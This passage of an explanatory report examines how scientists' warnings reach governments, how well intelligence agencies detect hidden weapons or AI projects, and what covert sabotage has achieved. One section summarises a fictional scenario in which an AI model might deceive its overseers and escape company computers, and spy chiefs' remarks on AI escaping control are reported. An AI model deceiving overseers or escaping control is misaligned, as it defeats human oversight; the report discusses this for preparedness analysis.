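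Grace also found no sign that Briggs's committee caused the later acceleration. Ord gives Szilard more credit for involving the government at all, but by his figures the first commitment was small. The programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than 100 times as much in the next three. Wellerstein admits that his alternative history is speculation, and that the committee may have kept some scientists from taking other war work. Still, even Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt had at first produced only a committee and some graphite.

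### What the scientists could no longer say

Wellerstein considers secrecy Szilard's most important contribution. It began with a few physicists withholding papers, followed by screening by journals, then civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, military secrecy. The people who set up these arrangements expected them to be temporary, and even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war.

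The scientists had much less say once the government had taken over. Roosevelt put a small political committee in charge of nuclear policy, and Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because some of them had thought harder about the consequences than the politicians had. By his account, Bohr still convinced Roosevelt in 1944 that the Soviet Union should learn about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Winston Churchill rejected the idea outright, though Soviet spies already had much of the information.

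Many of the scientists had joined the project to get the bomb before Germany did, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, told the staff of its Chicago laboratory about this conclusion.

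Seven of them, including Szilard, wrote a reply under the chairmanship of the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) called for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on a city. Their summary, reproduced by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, warned that the bomb could not remain an American secret for more than a few years, and that an arms race was certain unless countries agreed on effective international control.

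Franck took the report to Washington. The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, considered several ideas for a harmless demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. So the government did consider the Chicago group's main proposal, though only with advice from people who had leading roles in building the bomb.

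Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft, quoted in Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. In the milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he and 69 co-signers at the Chicago laboratory asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been told the full terms of surrender and given a chance to accept them. They also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race.

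Szilard sent the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves did not send it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, until August. An assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Ord says instead that James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, blocked the petition. The museum's account is more detailed and fits the surviving copy, which is in a file named after two of Stimson's aides. Ord also says that the petition encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and to dismiss many of the signatories.

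Groves thought the petition threatened the project's secrecy. There were good reasons to keep the bomb out of the newspapers during the war, but showing a classified petition to the president would have revealed nothing to Japan. The secrecy rules also meant that the signatories could object only through the chain of command, whose officials wanted the project to succeed. They could not lawfully take their objection to Congress or the public. The petition opens by referring to "discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware".

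Truman might well have rejected it anyway. His advisers had already considered a demonstration, and many expected an invasion of Japan to kill far more people than the bombs would.

The government also decided what the public learned afterwards. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves had commissioned it partly so that officials could prosecute scientists who revealed anything important it left out. The Franck Report came out in early 1946, but officials insisted on censoring some passages, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

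### MEDEA: scientists inside the satellite archive

By the early 1990s, US spy satellites had been photographing the world for 30 years. Environmental scientists wanted to use the pictures because old images of ice, forests and deserts show how much they have changed. Al Gore, first as a senator and then as vice president, urged the CIA to consider releasing environmental information from its secret data. The agency set up a task force, which by 1994 had become a programme called MEDEA. About 70 scientists received high-level security clearances, according to the National Security Archive's *Inside the CIA's Decades-Long Climate Spy Campaign* (2025). They studied how the satellites worked so they could advise on what the government could safely make public.

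At first the scientists had to view the images in "spy-proof bunkers", as one member told New Security Beat. In 1995 President Clinton signed an executive order releasing about 850,000 images from three early satellite programmes. John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, said in a 1996 speech that the task force had found the data could fill critical gaps in environmental science, according to the history website Bunk. He also said that scientists could study the data outside the intelligence agencies without exposing how those agencies worked.

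Much of the newer material stayed secret. The Christian Science Monitor's *Post-Cold-War Partners* described MEDEA members organising classified environmental data for scientists to use after its release in the following century. They had also used some of it to help rescuers after natural disasters. Some scientists doubted how useful the collection would be.

The programme's survival depended on who was in office. The Bush administration scrapped it, according to The Washington Times (2015). The Obama administration revived it in 2010 to study climate change and its possible effects on conflict. Senator John Barrasso had complained that the CIA should fight terrorism, not spy on sea lions. Israel (2010) reported in *Climate Intelligence Agency?* that the scientists would use only existing data or data gathered during spare satellite time, so normal intelligence work would suffer little.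 The government also released images of Arctic sea ice to help researchers separate summer melting from longer trends.

The CIA closed MEDEA again in 2015, days after Obama called climate change an immediate risk to national security. A spokesman told Defense One that the projects were complete (*CIA Ends Its Climate Research Program*, 2015). The agency said it would keep using the results and consulting outside experts.

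### Why the two cases went so differently

| | Szilard and his colleagues | MEDEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who started contact? | The scientists, who approached the US Navy and then the White House in 1939 | Gore, who pressed the CIA to open its archive |
| What could the scientists refuse? | At first, to publish or to help; later, only to take part themselves | To take part; their other research did not depend on the CIA |
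| What reached the public? | Some early results, then almost nothing until the government had used the bomb | About 850,000 old images, and later some pictures of sea ice |
| Who controlled the result? | Roosevelt, then Truman, through the army and a few advisers | The CIA and the White House, which could release data or end the programme |

The government had the final say in both cases. The MEDEA scientists wanted the government to release information, and once Clinton had released the images, no later president could take them back. Szilard, by contrast, was giving information to the government. His influence came from what he knew and could still publish, and he lost most of that influence as the government hired its own experts and made the subject secret. The six researchers with the pathogen finding would be in Szilard's position. If they want to know what officials do with their warning,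 or to be able to object in public later, they would do better to ask for this before they hand it over.

The comparison can't show that secrecy alone caused the difference. Szilard's group was working on a weapon in wartime, whereas MEDEA used photographs that had mostly lost their military value. MEDEA's members also did not ask the CIA to act against a danger, so we can learn little from their experience about what happens to people who do. Both cases are American and well known, and officials may have quietly dealt with other warnings that never became public.

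## How well do intelligence agencies detect catastrophic dangers?

Szilard knew from his own physics that a chain reaction might be possible. Intelligence officers usually have to infer what people in a distant laboratory are doing from photographs, intercepted messages and a few informants' reports. If the six researchers report the foreign laboratory, officers will try to check the claim with the same kinds of evidence, and the government may act on what they conclude.

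Nobody can work out a success rate from the public record, because inquiries tend to follow failures, while agencies keep many successes quiet to protect their sources. In a few well-documented cases, though, the reasons for success or failure are fairly clear.

### Biopreparat and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, then greatly expanded its work on them in a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described a programme far larger than Western agencies had believed, including work on plague as a weapon. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United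 States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

Western agencies had some evidence of Soviet work on biological weapons. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found believable. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

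Agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but badly misjudged its size. The main reason is that a weapons plant and a vaccine plant use much of the same equipment, and satellite photographs do not show what is growing in the tanks. Agencies needed a source inside the programme, and for 15 years they had none senior enough. The British and American governments had also given up biological weapons partly because they seemed to have little military use, and some of their officials assumed that Soviet planners agreed.

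Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, believed he had to bring about the apocalypse. According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device to cause earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

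The Aum cult had left plenty of clues. In June 1994 it killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where the police at first suspected a resident who had reported the attack. Later that year, investigators found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and a national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police were slow to act partly because Aum was a registered religious organisation, and the persecutions before 1945 had made Japanese officials wary of interfering with religion.

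Foreign agencies did no better. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 1995 that American agencies had given Aum almost no attention before the subway attack, although it had thousands of followers in Russia and an office in New York. The agencies mostly watched foreign governments and known terrorist groups, and Aum was neither.

The Japanese police planned a large raid on Aum for 22 March. Aum's leaders learned of the plan and attacked the subway two days earlier, largely to disrupt the raid. This supports keeping the date of a raid secret, since a target that is warned may act sooner. But the police might also have prevented the attack by acting months earlier on evidence that a newspaper had already published.

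Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near or medium term, because the few who have wanted to were far from capable of it. They suggest that agencies should use motive to decide whom to watch, since few ideologies could persuade a whole group to seek human extinction. This approach might have drawn attention to Aum, but it would not have helped with Biopreparat, whose scientists worked for an ordinary government with military aims.

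### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The British government had published similar claims in a dossier a few weeks earlier. The two countries invaded in March 2003. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the team they sent to find the weapons, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. The team found only old, abandoned munitions.

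Two official reviews examined the mistake. Lord Butler's review, published in Britain in July 2004, found that SIS had relied on a small number of human sources and came to doubt many of them when it rechecked them after the war. Butler also found that the public dossier left out the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about thin evidence, so readers thought the case was firmer than it was. He found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

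The Silberman-Robb commission reported in March 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mostly from one defector, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the CIA could not question him properly before the war. He later admitted that he had made the story up. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already identified one of the sources who seemed to support him as a fabricator, but had not withdrawn that source's reports.

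An earlier failure made this one more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than agencies had thought. Analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again, so they treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment. They also based later assessments on earlier ones without repeating how uncertain those had been.

The governments had an unusual chance to check the intelligence before they acted. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites, some on tips from Western agencies, but found no active weapons programmes. Butler was surprised that neither officials nor ministers had re-examined the intelligence as these results came in. The inspections worked as an outside check should, but the two governments went to war anyway.

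### The Khan network and Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who helped build his country's nuclear bomb with centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands. (A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate out the part a bomb needs.) He later sold the technology abroad through a network of traders and workshops. American and British officers recruited sources in the network and followed its dealings for several years. In October 2003 they had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

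Butler counted this as a major success. The Silberman-Robb commission broadly agreed but found that American agencies had overestimated how well Libya could use the equipment it had bought.

Khan's network was easier to find than a programme inside a single country's laboratories because it needed manufacturers, shippers and middlemen in several countries, and agencies could recruit or eavesdrop on them. Officers could also check informants' claims against cargo, for example by opening a crate that a source said held centrifuge parts. They had no similar way to check Curveball's claims about laboratories.

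Even so, the success came late. Khan's associates had begun selling to Iran in the late 1980s, and he later supplied North Korea. Once officers were inside the network, they had to decide how long to wait before acting. Waiting taught them more about the customers, but it also risked letting those customers receive more parts.

### Why most alarms can be false

Better sources would help agencies avoid errors like the one in the Iraq case, but even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare.

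Suppose an agency examines 100 suspect sites, of which two really hold a dangerous programme. Its methods raise an alarm at 90% of real sites and, by mistake, at 5% of innocent ones. On average the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sites | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Innocent sites | 4.9 | 93.1 | 98 |
| All sites | 6.7 | 93.3 | 100 |

Of the 6.7 alarms, 1.8 are true, or about 27%. The 5% false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false, and innocent sites outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1. The rate would have to fall below about 1.8% for an alarm to be more likely true than false, and to about 0.1% for 95% of alarms to be true.

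This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining new evidence with how common something already was. In a lecture published by MI5 (2023), its director general, Ken McCallum, said that the theorem underpins the service's daily work, though only a few specialists ever mention it by name. He also said that missing a real threat is worse than pursuing a false one. That makes sense when an officer is deciding whether to look into a lead, because a mistake wastes some time and intrudes unnecessarily on someone's privacy, but it makes much less sense when a minister is deciding whether to damage a building. If the government sabotaged every site that set off an alarm, it would hit about five innocent sites for every two dangerous ones.

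A second test makes the alarms much more reliable. If the agency rechecks the 6.7 alarms with an equally good but independent method, about 87% of the sites flagged by both tests will be dangerous. The method must be independent because two reports that both come from Curveball, for example, don't corroborate each other. The second test will also clear some dangerous sites, so the agency will now miss nearly one in five dangerous sites.

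Secrecy makes false alarms harder to correct. Scientists can answer an open accusation by producing their records or inviting inspectors, but if a government acts against their laboratory in secret, the people with the best evidence of a mistake don't know that anybody suspects them. The intelligence agency may not learn of the mistake either, since a wrecked laboratory looks much the same whether or not it was dangerous. The agency is therefore unlikely to learn its false-alarm rate, which officials would need to know before trusting the next alarm.

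An alarm that is 27% likely to be true still deserves attention, because the chance was only 2% before it. Officials could reasonably photograph the site again, recruit a source or ask the other government about it. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since in this example only about one in 470 sites without an alarm is dangerous. If the danger were great enough, a minister might even argue for drastic action at 27%, but the minister should know the number. That number is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. McCallum pointed out that there is too little terrorism to provide the large datasets that some statistical methods need. Secret programmes that could cause a global catastrophe are rarer still, so officials would largely be guessing how many of their 100 sites were dangerous.

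### What a hidden AI project would give away

A big AI project is easier to detect than a biological weapons programme because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and even commercial satellite pictures can show the power lines. The proposal also notes that a classified government project would probably have bought its chips through suppliers whose records investigators could trace.

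Researchers without secret sources already find many of these data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI uses land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. An agency could add intercepted messages and informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking the records of companies that supply other data-centre parts, and social media posts about construction. The absence of American papers on fission helped reveal the bomb project, and a secret AI project might be detected in the same way if a country's best researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

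*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a catastrophic-risk organisation, gives the most detailed public estimate of what outsiders could miss. It measures sites by how many H100s would provide the same computing power. The table below combines its findings with a rough calculation of how much training each site could do. The calculation assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and that a training run achieves 40% of that.

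| Size in H100s | Power | Operations in about ten months | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | 10²⁷ | Power lines, very large cooling plant, many staff |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers that look too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10²⁵ | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10²⁴ | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

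Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The 10,000 figure depends on one open study, in which a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, though four is a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published, so they could perhaps detect smaller sites.

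A determined government could hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can completely rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Even with its roof covered, a site still gives off heat and needs power. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might power a secret site without using the public grid.

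Sales records give another rough limit on how many AI chips a hidden project could have. Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for a very large hidden project, although nobody has shown that one exists. Much of the gap is probably ordinary purchases by small companies.

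How much this matters depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Several proposals for an international agreement would ban training runs above a fixed size, and Koopmanschap and Barten found limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. On the rough figures above, breaking the highest limit in ten months would take about 100,000 H100s, and a site that size is hard to hide. Breaking the lowest limit in the same time would take about 100 chips, which fit in a container. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing and to spread a run across several small sites, so a detection method that works now may stop working even if nobody tries to hide anything.

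Small sites also make false alarms a much worse problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least as large as a 1,000-chip site. Suppose there are 10,000, two of which hold a forbidden project, and the agency's methods are as good as in the earlier example. The agency would get about 500 false alarms and fewer than two true ones. Officials could send inspectors to 500 buildings if the countries concerned had agreed, but nobody could responsibly sabotage that many buildings when almost all the alarms are false.

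An agency that finds a data centre also can't tell from the outside what the chips are doing. The same building could run a shopping website, an ordinary chatbot or a secret military project, and its roof and electricity use would look much the same. To tell these apart, inspectors would need access to the site, for example to measure network traffic or rerun part of a declared training job. There is less need to spy on a government that agrees to such inspections.

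Algorithms are the hardest to observe. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics in somebody's head, which give off no heat and need no supply chain. RAND, an American research organisation, nevertheless warns AI developers that such ideas are hard to protect because they are compact, easy to pass on and can leak in many ways. A spy or a hacker might therefore find a new algorithm that a satellite never would. An agency that steals the algorithm also acquires it for its own side, which creates the conflict between reducing a global danger and gaining a national advantage that the six researchers have to worry about.

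### Danger inside a known company

The most dangerous AI system might be at a commercial company rather than a secret site. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a leading American company whose new model greatly speeds up its AI research. Tests suggest that the model could soon deceive its overseers and break out of the company's computers. The managers keep using it because they fear that a competitor will overtake them. Some employees think the government should know, but they do not know whom to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

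In this scenario, everybody knows where the data centre is, but the government lacks a way to hear from the people inside. To fill this gap, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with AI developers, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors who would work inside the companies. These measures are closer to nuclear safety inspection than to espionage. They would have limits, because the company's own testers in the scenario cannot tell whether the model is behaving well or only pretending to, and an auditor would have the same difficulty. A later section discusses who sees the results when governments test models.

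The scenario is fiction, meant to expose gaps in preparation rather than to predict the future. But it suggests that an agency could look in the wrong place if it treated dangerous AI only as something foreign governments hide.

### What agencies now say they watch

In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, McCallum said that MI5 had to think about "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human control (quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on those risks). He said he was not predicting a Hollywood film, but that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He spoke more briefly about existing threats, saying that would-be terrorists were trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks (MI5, 2025).

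A year later McCallum announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which brings together experts from several bodies to separate real threats from hype. Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026) reports that he also said AI could change the danger from biological weapons. He acknowledged that humans have never faced an opponent that can out-think them. This is a serious problem for an agency that judges threats largely by comparing them with earlier ones.

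The United States has meanwhile cut back on long-term analysis. Every four years, the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group published *Global Trends*, a public report on the next two decades. In August 2025 Gabbard's office announced that it was closing the group, saying that a draft of the next edition had violated analytical standards to push a political agenda. The group's forerunners had warned in 2008 that a new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic by 2025, but most governments were still badly prepared when COVID-19 arrived.

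Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further than McCallum in a speech in Doha on 5 December 2026. ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that she said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, including help with chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure and on the encryption that protects the economy. She also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as imminent. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, she said that her officers were "with the labs" and that this gave them a privileged view.

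The public can learn from these speeches what the agencies worry about, but not how well they would detect it. Metreweli did not publish the evidence for "imminent", and people outside the service can't know whether her speech left out caveats that are in the classified version, as the Iraq dossier did. That same week, the US National Security Agency said that discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, then corrected this almost at once by explaining that it saw no immediate and widespread danger yet, according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*.

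Metreweli's own proposals depended less on secret detection than one might expect from a spy chief. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that she wanted developers to let outsiders test their models before release, and that she thought Western countries could agree with China on crisis hotlines and incident reporting. A hotline could help with the many false alarms, because officials worried about an unusual data centre could ask about it before acting, though it would not expose a government determined to lie.

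## Has covert action slowed dangerous programmes, and what else did it do?

If officials check the six researchers' report and correctly conclude that the foreign laboratory is dangerous, they still have to decide whether secret action would help. An operation might wreck equipment that the laboratory replaces within a month, or lead its government to spend ten times as much on the work.

It helps to judge every past case by the same three measures. The first is delay gained, the extra time a programme needed because of the operation. This is always an estimate, because nobody can observe how fast the programme would otherwise have gone. The second is reaction provoked, or what the target did next, such as retaliating, spending more or hiding better. The third is harm to people who had no part in the programme or in the decision to attack it. Israel's air strike on Iraq in 1981 and the recent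 strikes on Iran were not covert, but they had the same aim as sabotage and left better evidence.

### Norwegian heavy water

Nearly all the heavy water that German physicists used in place of graphite came from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. Britain first tried to destroy the plant in November 1942 by sending soldiers in two gliders. Both gliders crashed, and 41 soldiers and airmen died, including some whom German forces captured and executed.

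On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant. They destroyed about 500 kg of heavy water and the equipment that concentrated it, and escaped without killing anyone. The plant was producing again within a few months. American bombers attacked it that November and killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. When the Germans then tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 14 Norwegians and four Germans. Members of the local resistance had asked London beforehand whether the result was worth the reprisals they expected, and London told them to go ahead, but the ferry passengers could not be consulted.

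The sabotage of Norwegian heavy water production probably delayed a German reactor, but it made little difference to a bomb that Germany was not seriously trying to build. Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German reactor groups, later said that the loss of Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany had no working reactor by the end of the war. The last German experiment, in early 1945, did fall short partly for lack of it. But even with a working reactor, Germany would have been far from a bomb. German leaders had decided against a full-scale bomb effort in 1942, before commandos got into the Vemork heavy water plant, because they did not expect a weapon in time to affect the war.

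The Allies did not know this, and the attacks were reasonable given what they did know. They also had little to fear from the German reaction, since Britain and Germany were already at war. The German commanders mainly responded by adding guards and moving the stock. A government that sabotages a foreign laboratory in peacetime, however, risks starting a conflict.

### The Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. Israel announced the raid, and the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it.

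Supporters of the raid say it denied Iraq the plutonium for a bomb. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, thanked the general who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981 for making the American war against Iraq much easier.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to reach a more mixed conclusion. She found that the raid triggered a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite this and a great deal of waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the site where Osirak had stood.

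Whether the raid gained any time depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he was going to build a bomb anyway, the raid delayed him by forcing him onto a slower route. But if he would otherwise have stayed undecided for years, it prompted him to commit to building one. Critics also doubt that Osirak would have helped him much. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and if Iraq had broken the rules, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

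The raid also left other governments less able to see what Iraq was doing. French technicians worked at Osirak, and international inspectors had access to it. Nobody outside Iraq was watching the programme that replaced it, which is partly why Western agencies were so surprised by what inspectors found after the 1991 war. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The political scientist Scott Silverstone uses the term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

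Osirak may not be typical. In 2007, for example, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, and Syria never rebuilt it. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are rare, so any general rule rests on a few cases.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. Most researchers believe the United States and Israel made it, though neither government has officially said so. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges.

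David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reached a similar figure in December 2010. They used inspectors' counts of the machines at Natanz, published in reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The number enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in January 2010. Albright's group thought the attack had probably set Iran back for a time, partly because it had limited materials for building replacements.

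American officials have claimed a delay of eighteen months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a journal for student research. The loss of centrifuges does not by itself explain such a long delay. If a plant loses 1,000 of 9,000 identical machines and never replaces them, production takes one-eighth longer, which adds about six and a half weeks to a year's work. Iran did replace its machines. A two-year delay would require something more, such as engineers losing trust in their equipment and no longer expanding the plant.

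Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout, from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's judgement that Stuxnet at best caused "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". The stock might have grown faster without the attack, so its growth doesn't rule out a delay, but it is hard to reconcile with a long one.

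Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage from Stuxnet circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the attack may even have helped Iran. As Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* explains, she argues that a cyber attack could have caused a valuable delay if Iran had begun to make weapons-grade uranium, but in 2009 and 2010 it had not. She also argues that the attack revealed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise never have found, and so encouraged it to improve its security.

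Much of this dispute comes from measuring different things. Albright counted broken machines, Lindsay looked at the rate of enrichment, and Barzashka asked how much closer to or further from a bomb Iran was. Nearly 1,000 centrifuges could have broken without much effect on the enrichment rate or Iran's progress towards a bomb. Histories of the operation report that American officials also hoped it would persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. If it helped prevent a war in those years, the enrichment figures would not show this.

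The program spread to about 100,000 computers around the world, so security researchers found it and other governments could study it. It is not known to have broken machinery anywhere else. American officials later blamed Iran for cyber attacks on US banks and on Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Many analysts see these attacks as retaliation, although Iran was also angry about sanctions.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

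The largest fall in Iran's stock of enriched uranium came from a published agreement, the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran gave up about 98% of the stock and accepted tight limits and inspections. Supporters of sabotage can fairly argue that Stuxnet gave negotiators more time, though nobody can say how much. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to break the deal's limits the following year.

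Sabotage also resumed, and Iran responded quickly. After an attack killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020, Iran's parliament took only days to pass a law requiring more enrichment and allowing fewer inspections. On 11 April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Iran blamed Israel for both attacks. Its leaders presented the decision to enrich to 60% as a response to the explosion, though Iran may have wanted the higher level anyway for use in bargaining.

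By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of this 60% uranium. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. That month Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. They went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and most of the fighting ended in April.

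Before the 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb within three to six months if it chose to. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, and two months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran's nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*. By these estimates, the 2025 strikes added about six months. Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, thought the strikes had achieved more. He told Israel National News, in *The threat from Isfahan*, that they had delayed the programme substantially, though perhaps by no more than another two or three years. He seems to have meant the programme as a whole, whereas the American estimate is for a first bomb.

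Both estimates are now harder to check. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). In November 2026 they still could not say where the uranium enriched to 60% was, or what had happened to another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

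The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 in September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Iran says the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An Iranian clerical body has also urged the country to study leaving the treaty that forbids it nuclear weapons, the Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reports.

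Iran is quickly building a large underground complex at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, and nobody outside the country knows what it is for. Gulf News' *Iran's mysterious underground complex* (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security could not rule out a nuclear purpose but had no evidence of one. Inspectors might have been able to find out if they had been in the country.

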